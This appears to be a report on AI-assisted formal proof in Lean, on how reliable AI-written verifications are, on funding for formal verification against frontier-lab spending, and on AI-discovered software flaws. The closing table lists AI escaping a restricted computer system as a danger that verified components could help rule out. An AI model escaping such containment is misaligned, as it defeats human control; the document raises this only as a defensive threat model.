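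AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof, failed on most of the problems it tried. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that it solved nine of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (9%). Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) reports that a much simpler agent, which alternated between asking a language model for a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. So the extra components in AlphaProof Nexus saved money, but most of its ability came from the language model.

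OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is as hard as exactly solving the hardest problems in a very large class. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) recounts her saying that OpenAI's proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The Lean proof gave mathematicians good reason to believe the result before they understood it.

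The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's system found a method that, for every such c, takes fewer steps than this bound when n is large enough. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the manuscript and Lean code are public, and that the result does not give a practical shortcut for every difficult problem. Anthropic also had its own refutation, and a Claude model had found the main algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Because the two companies reached the same result within days of each other, a grant to either would have changed very little.

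A Lean file that comes with a paper does not always prove what the paper claims. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard considers 290 of OpenAI's theorems that have Lean code. In about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered more than that, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily think it did.

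OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, has a related problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can be true even if the written argument is wrong. Lean's record in the October release is still good, because the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

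### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, so Claude's task was to translate known mathematics into Lean and fill in every step. It followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, which assumes that a solution exists for a prime exponent p and derives a contradiction:

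- The solution defines a curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve.
- Wiles's work, completed with Richard Taylor, shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
- By a theorem of Ken Ribet, the curve would also have to correspond to a modular form of a particularly simple kind.
- No modular form of that kind exists, so neither does the solution.

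The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on a large body of mathematics that nobody had formalized. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run from 7 to 17 August 2026 that used 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote one line, the statement of the goal, and otherwise only commented on priorities or offered encouragement, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

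The first attempts failed. Anthropic says the agents quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform for large formalization projects. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, names Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha as the platform's builders. Peng also works at Anthropic.

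Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the theorems it depends on, so agents can find what to prove next and work on different branches in parallel. It stores statements separately from proofs, which speeds up compilation. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can search for an existing result instead of proving it again. Before starting on a statement, agents usually asked others to check that it was true. The kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement, but the check helped agents avoid wasting time looking for one.

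On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the remaining work on a theorem by Barry Mazur. They finished the last part at about 9:40 the same evening.

The run produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. That is about 460 tokens for every line of the finished proof, far more than a line of code contains, so most of the output was presumably reasoning and abandoned attempts. The model was general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three ordinary subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. People without a laboratory's computers can therefore produce proofs at this level.

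Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof, so he compiled it on a machine with 96 processor cores and confirmed it with comparator. In *FLT* (2026), also on Xena, he explains that the proof's main argument works only for exponents of at least 17. An earlier Lean proof by four mathematicians, called flt-regular, covers every odd prime exponent below 37, including those the main argument misses. Claude adapted 106 files from flt-regular and from Buzzard's Fermat project at Imperial College London.

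Buzzard is continuing that project, for which he has a five-year public grant of £1 million. He promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Claude's proof goes further. But he also promised to add basic definitions from modern number theory to Mathlib, and to write a guide that lets people explore a more modern proof than the one Claude followed. Claude's run did neither, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the code is not yet ready to be accepted into Mathlib.

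Experts disagree about how useful the code is to others. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that it probably has little lasting value, because the theorem was not in doubt and people will not build on the code. They report that the sphere-packing team tried to clean up the code from Math, Inc.'s Gauss, then found it easier to start again, still with help from AI. But Buzzard also told Anthropic that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". The two judgments are compatible, because Claude could build thousands of theorems on its own earlier ones, while mathematicians need definitions that are general enough for other projects.

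### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s where the sum does not converge. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes below any number stays very close to a known estimate.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that took much more human expertise than the Fermat run. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months, and Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million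 lines of Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Nobody could have refereed such a proof in the usual way. Eight days earlier, however, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. By the next day, volunteers had answered all four, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had checked it carefully.
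- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof.
- Does the code prove that statement? Comparator and con-leche, a checker with its own proof of correctness, both confirmed that it does.
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Buzzard illustrates the first question with an easy misstatement of Fermat's theorem that omits "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean would still accept it as a statement, but nobody could prove it, so people would notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because someone can prove it without noticing the mistake, as with the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies.

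Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis has the unusual advantage of being only a few lines long. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions for Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups.

The fourth question worried people most because of that summer's kernel bugs. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks, logged as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Andrew Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so it matters that other people have repeated them.

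Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is a small fraction of the length of Mathlib, so a team of specialists could realistically study it. The reduction also suggests that the length of AI-written proofs is partly a temporary problem, though a short proof can still be hard to understand.

### What the same models do for software

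All the theorems in the table belong to mathematics or theoretical computer science, and none is about a program that people run. There is less evidence on software, but some of it is encouraging.

Soon after Anthropic released its coding agent, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to act as "project manager". Galois, which created the Ivory language for HACMS, had not expected a general-purpose agent to be this good. In the Fermat run, Prove2Me and a few short messages provided most of that management. Claude also needed little guidance to produce a verified version of the compression library zlib.

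A rough calculation shows what this pace could mean for software. People needed 11 person-years to write seL4's 200,000 lines of proof.

- At the speed of the Fermat run: 13 million lines ÷ 11 days is about 1.2 million lines a day, so 200,000 lines would take about four hours.
- If the Fermat proof could shrink as much as the Riemann proof did: it would have about 57,000 lines, or 5,200 for each day of the run, so 200,000 lines would take about 39 days.

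Proofs about operating systems differ from proofs about number theory, and the seL4 proof uses Isabelle, so neither figure is a forecast. But even if a real project took ten times as long as the slower estimate, it would take about a year, and the work of writing the proof would no longer be the main reason to leave a small, critical program unverified.

The checker con-leche is itself an example of useful verified software. Its creator, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wanted a checker that could not have bugs like those in the official kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that on 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified every step in set theory. The result could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow, so Breitner abandoned it but reused one of its components. Less than four months after the first request, people were using con-leche on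 the Riemann proof.

Con-leche's whole specification is that it must never accept a proof of a false statement. Most software has no requirement that is so simple and covers so much of what users care about. Con-leche's users also wanted a proof of correctness badly enough to switch programs, which few customers do.

In July 2026, Microsoft researchers reported on verifying algorithms in the company's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, with Aeneas, which turns Rust programs into mathematical functions in Lean. Suppose a Rust function adds 1 to a 32-bit counter in place. Aeneas translates it into a function that takes the old value and returns the new one, or an error if the new value doesn't fit in 32 bits. An engineer or an AI model can then prove that the function returns x + 1 for every x below 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number.

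This translation is possible because Rust lets only one part of a program change a value at a time. The proof still depends on Aeneas translating the program correctly and on the compiler preserving the program's meaning. SymCrypt matters because people already use it. But the work is weaker evidence about AI than the Fermat run, since much of the credit belongs to Aeneas, which researchers presented in 2022, before general-purpose models could write long proofs.

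Finding proofs more effectively does not correct a bad specification, and Bursuc and colleagues judged about a quarter of the specifications they inspected to be faulty. AI reviewers can help, as they did with the *Annals* theorems, but someone still has to know what the program is meant to do.

### What the laboratories took from others

Anthropic supplied the models and the computing, and employed the mathematician who guided the Riemann proof. Much of the rest came from outside.

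| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | Published work by Wiles and others | Alpöge and Claude |
| Lean proof | Claude | Claude, with Alpöge |
| Formal statement | Matches Mathlib's | Mathlib's |
| Existing Lean proofs | Mathlib, flt-regular, Imperial's Fermat project | Mathlib |
| Outside checkers | Comparator, nanoda | Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and others |

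Public research money paid for some of this work, though not as part of a programme to speed up AI. Loeffler and Stoll added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The European Research Council supported Loeffler. The donor-funded Lean FRO launched comparator in June 2026, two months before the Fermat run began.

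Without public work, the laboratories could probably have replaced the existing proofs. Models that write 13 million lines in 11 days could prove most of Mathlib's theorems again, and adapting 106 files from earlier projects probably saved Claude days rather than years. This would have been much harder with earlier models. AI companies used Lean and Mathlib to train and test their systems while those systems were still weak, so public work probably brought the laboratories' success forward by more than its share of the final proofs suggests.

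The statements and checkers are harder to replace because their value depends on who made them. If Anthropic had written its own definition of the zeta function, proof assistant and checker, the same 17 million lines might have been just as correct, but outsiders would have had to examine all three before believing the result. They were able to settle the question in a day because independent experts had already agreed on the statement and several people with no stake in the proof had written checkers.

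The laboratories' results therefore support ARIA's decision not to pay a separate organization to compete at finding proofs, but they do not show that verification as a whole would have advanced as quickly on commercial money alone. A software company can likewise use its own AI to prove that its product meets a specification, but customers will want outsiders to have approved the specification and checked the proof.

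Laboratories have begun to contribute to these shared resources. Anthropic offers mathematicians free or discounted subscriptions and research credits, and its grants for larger projects could pay for improvements to Lean or Mathlib, which would help with maintenance. Money from other donors would be more useful for independent checkers, since people have less reason to trust a checker funded mainly by the company submitting the proofs.

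## How the efforts compare in size and in what they pay for

Public agencies and donors have committed roughly $160–190 million to AI-assisted formal verification, and investors have added about $590 million. These sums are large for a field that had fewer than 5,000 experts in 2006, but tiny compared with the budgets of the companies behind the Fermat and Riemann proofs. Anthropic currently spends more than the public and philanthropic total on computing every two days.

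### The sums side by side

The table converts pounds at $1.35. The companies and the Mathlib Initiative have not said how long their money will last, so their yearly figures are based on an assumed three years, the period that Alex Gerko's gift to the Lean FRO covers. In the last column, "software only" means the aim is secure or correct software, not protection from dangerous AI.

| Effort | Sum | Years | Per year | Mainly buys | Open results? | AI safety a stated aim? |
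|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (DARPA) | Unknown | 2012–2017 | Unknown | Use in real systems | Partly | Software only |
| PROVERS (DARPA) | Unknown | 42 months | Unknown | Tools, use in real systems | Partly | Software only |
| expMath (DARPA) | $34–65 million (estimate) | 2026–2029 | $11–22 million | Finding proofs, formalizing statements | Encouraged | No |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | $80 million (£59 million) | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | $23 million | Tools, use in real systems | Mostly | Yes |
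| AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | Late 2025 to late 2028 | $10.5 million | Finding proofs, formalizing statements, tools | Yes | No |
| Lean FRO | At least $12 million | 2023 to mid-2028 | $4–7 million (estimate) | Tools | Yes | No |
| Mathlib Initiative | $5 million | From 2025 | $1.7 million | Libraries | Yes | No |
| Harmonic | $295 million | Raised by November 2025 | $98 million | Finding proofs | Few | No |
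| Axiom | $264 million | Raised by March 2026 | $88 million | Finding proofs, libraries | Partly | Software only |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million | Unknown | $9 million | Finding proofs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sequent | $2.2 million | Raised in November 2026 | $0.7 million | Use in real systems | Unknown | Software only |

Leaving out the unknown sums, the totals are:

- Public money: $114–145 million.
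- Philanthropic money, including Amazon's gift to the Lean FRO: about $48 million.
- Public and philanthropic money together: $162–193 million, or $50–64 million a year.
- Venture capital: $588 million, or about $196 million a year.

The yearly figure for public and philanthropic funding applies only from March 2026, when expMath's contracts began, to the end of 2027, when ARIA's programme ends. The Lean FRO's yearly figure is its estimated budget, part of which comes from donors who have not said how much they gave.

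Some of the money appears in more than one announcement. The AI for Math Fund's $31.5 million includes its first $18 million, and ARIA's £59 million includes both the £18 million it moved into tooling and the £22 million for cybersecurity. Harmonic is funded by venture capital, so its $300,000 gift to the Lean FRO is counted only once, under Harmonic. The amount of DARPA's support for Math, Inc. is not known, and the table leaves it out. Two related efforts, XTX's Langlands Lab at Imperial and the National Science Foundation's new institute for computer-aided reasoning, would add about $19 million.

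How firm the public and philanthropic money is depends on the stage it has reached:

- **Announced:** about $128 million, from ARIA, the AI for Math Fund and gifts to the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. DARPA has not announced a total for expMath.
- **Awarded:** about $118 million. This consists of $18 million in first-round AI for Math grants, $17 million in gifts, $10 million in three expMath contracts, $30 million for ARIA's cybersecurity projects and $43 million for its tooling. The tooling figure is ARIA's planned spending, which Ammann described in May 2026 as fully funded.
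- **Spent:** probably much less, because most of these grants began in the past 15 months. In the first months of UCLA's $5 million contract, DARPA had committed only 9% of the money.

The venture figures are cash that investors agreed to pay. The valuations of Harmonic and Axiom, about $3 billion combined, are estimates of what the companies are worth, not money they can spend.

The trading firm XTX Markets and its founder, Gerko, gave $41.5 million of the roughly $48 million in philanthropy, unless Amazon's gift was much larger than $5 million. If they lost interest, Amazon would be the only remaining known donor to have given on a similar scale.

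### Set against the frontier laboratories

Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing shows that it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

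OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

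The largest technology companies spend far more still, mainly on data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives their latest forecasts for 2026 capital spending: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta.

| Yearly spending | Amount | Compared with public and philanthropic money | Compared with venture capital for provers |
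|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $19 billion | 300–380 times | 97 times |
| Anthropic's computing, at the rate of late 2026 | $40 billion | 625–800 times | 200 times |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | $50 billion | 780–1,000 times | 255 times |
| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 11,000–15,000 times | 3,700–3,800 times |

Renaissance Philanthropy calls the AI for Math Fund "one of the largest philanthropic commitments ever" to AI for mathematics. Anthropic spends the same amount on computing in about seven hours. Microsoft recently cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity. That $5 billion would fund all the public and philanthropic efforts for about 80 to 100 years.

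The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some spending twice. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The capital spending also pays for buildings and chips that will be used for years, and for services unrelated to frontier models.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the laboratories spend most of their money on things other than proofs. They don't publish the share that goes to mathematics or verification, but it is possible to work out how small that share could be and still match the earmarked money:

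- Public and philanthropic money as a share of OpenAI's 2025 research budget: $50–64 million ÷ $19 billion, or about 0.3%.
- The same with venture capital included: $246–260 million ÷ $19 billion, or about 1.3–1.4%.

OpenAI's 372 mathematical results suggest, but don't prove, that it spends at least the smaller share. Models also get better at proofs from training on ordinary programming and reasoning, and no budget would list that training under verification. The ratios in the table therefore overstate the competing effort, but the laboratories probably still spend more on proof-finding than the earmarked funders do.

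The gap has also widened quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, the year before ARIA's programme began, which was about 19 times ARIA's yearly budget. Its current rate of spending is about 1,750 times that budget, which has not changed. Anthropic is unlikely to cut back soon, since it has signed $630 billion of computing contracts and cannot cancel 70% of them by value (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

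Even if DARPA's software programmes turned out to cost as much as all the other public and philanthropic efforts combined, Anthropic's computing would still cost at least 300 times as much. The missing budgets matter more for judging what the earmarked money pays for.

### Most of the money pays for finding proofs

If all the venture capital and all of expMath are counted as funding for finding proofs, that category receives $622–653 million, or about five-sixths of the combined total. Tools and libraries, including ARIA's toolkit, receive about $60 million, or 8%. ARIA's cybersecurity projects, the main known spending on using formal verification in real systems, receive $30 million, or 4%. The AI for Math Fund accounts for most of the rest.

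This exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. Axiom releases libraries, Harmonic now sells checks of real software and hardware, and counting PROVERS would add an unknown amount to the funding for tools and use. But the largest share of earmarked money goes to the part of verification capability that general models have improved most.

Most of the efforts depend on Lean, which is free software. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has an estimated budget of about 2% of the efforts' combined annual spending, yet Harmonic, Axiom, most of the AI for Math grants and much of expMath could hardly work without Lean. The main exceptions are ARIA's toolkit and Sequent, which uses HOL4.

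Many of the efforts also rent the same commercial models, so some of the earmarked money goes to the frontier laboratories or their suppliers. ARIA's cybersecurity teams, for example, could spend more than half of their £22 million on computing. Renting models is a sensible way to produce proofs, but it leaves less than the headline figure for specifying, building and testing software.

### Speed, flexibility and ownership

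Venture capital moves fastest once a company has something to show. Axiom raised $200 million five months after its first $64 million, and Harmonic's last two rounds were four months apart. Agencies and donors take longer to get from opening a call to starting or choosing the work:

- ARIA's cybersecurity projects: about four months, from May 2026 to a planned start in September.
- AI for Math Fund, first round: nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025.
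- expMath: almost eleven months, from April 2025 to March 2026.

Designing a programme takes further time before the call opens. Some delay allows careful selection; the AI for Math Fund, for example, had 280 applications to read. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold each year, so it roughly triples in nine to eleven months. An applicant who proposes a better prover will be competing with very different models by the time the grant arrives.

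The efforts also differ in how easily they can change direction. ARIA could drop its machine-learning grant before choosing a winner, while DARPA has already signed three-year contracts with expMath's teams. The AI for Math Fund can change what it asks for in each new round but has less control over grants it has already made. The Lean FRO plans only six months ahead, so it can quickly drop work that AI agents make less useful. Companies can move into a new market immediately, as Harmonic did with C and Verilog, but their investors will expect that market to be large.

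Flexibility matters most for work that general models might overtake. Harmonic, Axiom and the expMath teams that build provers are most at risk of being overtaken, though the companies can respond quickly. ARIA's toolkit is also at risk because it is a large software project, and AI agents are getting good at those. Paying people to review Mathlib's definitions is less risky, since better models produce more definitions to review.

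Grants mostly produce results that anyone can use. The AI for Math Fund requires teams to publish their work, and ARIA's tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default. Ammann allows more secrecy in applications, arguing that a product someone can sell is more likely to reach users. The cybersecurity teams own their software but must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check the work and the teams still have something to sell. DARPA encourages openness in expMath but does not require it. Harmonic and Axiom keep their provers private, so if either company closed, most of what its investors paid for could disappear, though Axiom's published libraries would survive.

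### What little of the money reaches

Writing and checking specifications is not the main purpose of any effort in the table. ARIA pays for some of it through its research on how people review AI's work and its applications projects. The *Annals* dataset is a good example of the skill involved, but its statements are theorems, which a water plant's engineers can't use to specify what the plant must never do.

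Ammann lists 39 kinds of system that verification might eventually cover, from medical devices and water treatment to climate models and health records. One project for each kind would cost about £107 million at the £2.75 million average of ARIA's cybersecurity projects, nearly twice the budget of the whole programme. That would pay for a first verified component in each area. The estimate is probably too low for physical systems, because those teams would need a world model as well as a specification.

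Few funders pay for such world models. ARIA's nine early applications projects built some, but the programme then dropped its second round of physical applications. Its theory teams are still developing a language for describing power grids and epidemics, and somebody will have to pay engineers to write the descriptions. ARIA is also the only funder in the table with AI safety as a stated aim. Its budget is about a tenth of the combined total, and much of it now goes to protecting ordinary software.

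Funding that ends on a fixed date is poorly suited to upkeep. One change to seL4 required about a person-year of proof repairs, and AI-written libraries contain far more proofs to repair. PROVERS develops tools for this work, but tools don't provide a permanent team. An endowment paying out 4% a year would need $100–175 million to cover the Lean FRO's estimated budget indefinitely. That is about as much as all the public and philanthropic money counted here, and it would maintain and improve only one proof assistant. Amazon's support makes such an endowment less urgent for Lean, but ARIA's toolkit has no comparable donor.

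Adoption also costs money after the proof is finished. Ammann says a proof has little value unless other organizations trust it enough to use it. For example, a hospital that gets a verified infusion pump controller from a supplier needs evidence that the proof applies to the exact version inside the pump. Ammann wants research on how to provide such evidence, and cryptography might help. Then somebody has to install the controller, train the staff and replace the old pumps. DARPA's Capstone projects pay for this kind of work on military platforms, and ARIA may give extra money to teams close to a usable product. No effort in the table has a budget for helping hospitals, water companies or other civilian operators switch.

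## Whether earmarked funding can change which capabilities arrive first

Frontier laboratories spend hundreds of times more than earmarked funders. A small grant can still bring a verified product forward by months if it pays for a task that has little other funding and is holding up the rest of the project.

### How much time a grant can save

Suppose one stage of a project, such as writing the specifications for a water plant's software, will take another T months. Raising the spending on it by a share x multiplies its speed by (1 + x)ᵉ, where e measures how well money turns into speed. If e is 1, doubling the money doubles the speed. If e is 0, more money makes no difference. The time saved is:

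- T × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + x)ᵉ)

Take T = 24 months and e = 0.5, which means that quadrupling the money doubles the speed. Then add $10 million:

- In a huge field that already spends $1 billion, the grant adds 1%. It saves 24 × (1 − 1 ÷ √1.01), or about 0.12 months, which is less than four days.
- In a neglected field that spends $40 million, it adds 25%. It saves 24 × (1 − 1 ÷ √1.25), or about 2.5 months.
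- If the funded stage governs only 12 of the 24 months, the saving in the neglected field falls to 12 × (1 − 1 ÷ √1.25), or about 1.3 months.

These inputs are illustrative. The 2.5-month figure falls to 1.3 months if e is 0.25 and rises to 4.8 months if e is 1. But the contrast between the two fields is large enough to hold for most reasonable inputs. Adding all the public and philanthropic money to Anthropic's computing budget would shorten a 24-month schedule by about half a day.

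The last case assumes the stages follow one another. If they run at the same time, speeding up the shorter one saves no time. A team that needs 24 months to agree on what a water plant must never do, and spends ten months of that time writing proofs, won't finish sooner with a faster prover.

Funders could measure most of the inputs. Budgets give x, except where companies keep their spending secret, and project records show how long each stage took. Measuring e is harder, but funders could estimate it from Mathlib, where anyone can count the contributions that reviewers handle. If the money for reviewing rose by 25% and the reviewers handled 12% more contributions a month, e would be about 0.5, since √1.25 is about 1.12. T is a forecast, and ARIA's experience shows how quickly such forecasts go out of date.

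Saving 2.5 months reverses the order only if the defence would otherwise have arrived less than 2.5 months after the attack. Usually nobody knows the gap. If the defence is equally likely to arrive at any time from 12 months before the attack to 36 months after it, it has a 12 in 48 chance of arriving first, or 25%. Saving 2.5 months raises that to about 30%, saving 1.3 months to about 28%, and saving 0.12 months barely changes it.

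A change of a few percentage points can matter a lot if the danger is serious. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that small speed-ups matter more when AI is improving quickly, because its abilities can change greatly within a few months. Even if the defence arrives after the threat, speeding it up shortens the time people are exposed.

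### Cyberattack, where AI already finds flaws at scale

Cyberattack is the best test case because attackers and defenders both leave records. The main record is the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), which gives each known software flaw a number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI.

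A recorded flaw isn't an attack, and the public is safer if defenders find it first and fix it, though fixing a flaw takes much longer than finding it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets companies and open-source developers use its Mythos model to look for flaws. Anthropic also publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026).

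| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic notes that a released fix may not yet be widely installed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reports that only 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings were marked as fixed. The ledger probably lags behind the total of 629, because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

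Both counts may overstate the problem. They leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026). Those companies can move quickly. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Some of the reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

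People have to examine the possible flaws, and Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of possible flaws rose by 45%, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 7%. As with the faster prover, more AI for finding flaws does little good when the people who judge and repair them are already overloaded.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* distinguishes a late response from a widening gap, which helps in interpreting these figures. The response is late if new capabilities arrive faster than people can respond to them, but the gap between capabilities and protection widens only if capabilities also grow faster than protection. A growing backlog of unfixed reports shows that the response is late, but not necessarily that the gap is widening, because attackers gain only from the flaws they manage to use.

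Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) puts the share at about 1%, and in July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people to find flaws more than to exploit them. Across all CVEs, VulnCheck's figure has stayed at about 1.4%. But if the share holds steady while the number of known flaws doubles, the number exploited will also roughly double.

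Google's count, which must use a narrower definition, also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig 2026, in *Google*). That is an increase of two-thirds, from about 11 a month to 18. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to flaws for which a fix already exists. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI may be making this easier. Publishing a fix therefore helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it, which is a good reason to remove flaws before release.

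### What "first" can still mean

The offence date arrives only once AI can cheaply exploit flaws as well as find them. AI can already find flaws in much existing software, and the exploitation figures suggest that it is becoming able to exploit them cheaply too. No grant can now make verified defences arrive first for that software as a whole, but a funder can still try to replace particular components before attackers reach them.

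Funders need to choose well which components to verify, because attackers ignore most flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams set priorities by looking at which flaws attackers exploit, which machines are exposed and how much damage a break-in would do. Funders could use the same criteria.

Other protections are also sometimes cheaper than proofs. Anthropic's dashboard lists about 95 flaws by CVE number, and roughly two-thirds are memory errors, in which a program uses memory outside its allotted space or memory it has already released. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these without a new proof for each program. Rewriting the software costs money, but it doesn't depend on better theorem provers.

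Catching other flaws on the list does require a specification. In wolfSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, one function failed to check the tag that shows whether anyone has altered an encrypted message. A memory-safe rewrite could contain the same mistake. Trying to prove that the function rejects every message with a wrong tag would have exposed it, if someone had thought to specify that requirement.

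With new software, earmarked funding has a better chance of changing which capabilities arrive first. AI writes much of this software, and a program released with a proof never has the flaws that the proof rules out. The order is also undecided for several dangers less familiar than software bugs, though proofs would help with only some of them.

| Danger | Is the order still open? | What a proof could rule out | Main obstacle |
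|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software already in wide use | Mostly not | Memory errors, missing security checks | Replacing code that people depend on |
| Flaws in new software | Yes | The same flaws, before release | Specifications, and buyers who demand proofs |
| AI escaping from a restricted computer system | Yes | Escape through the verified parts | Hardware, and unverified parts of the system |
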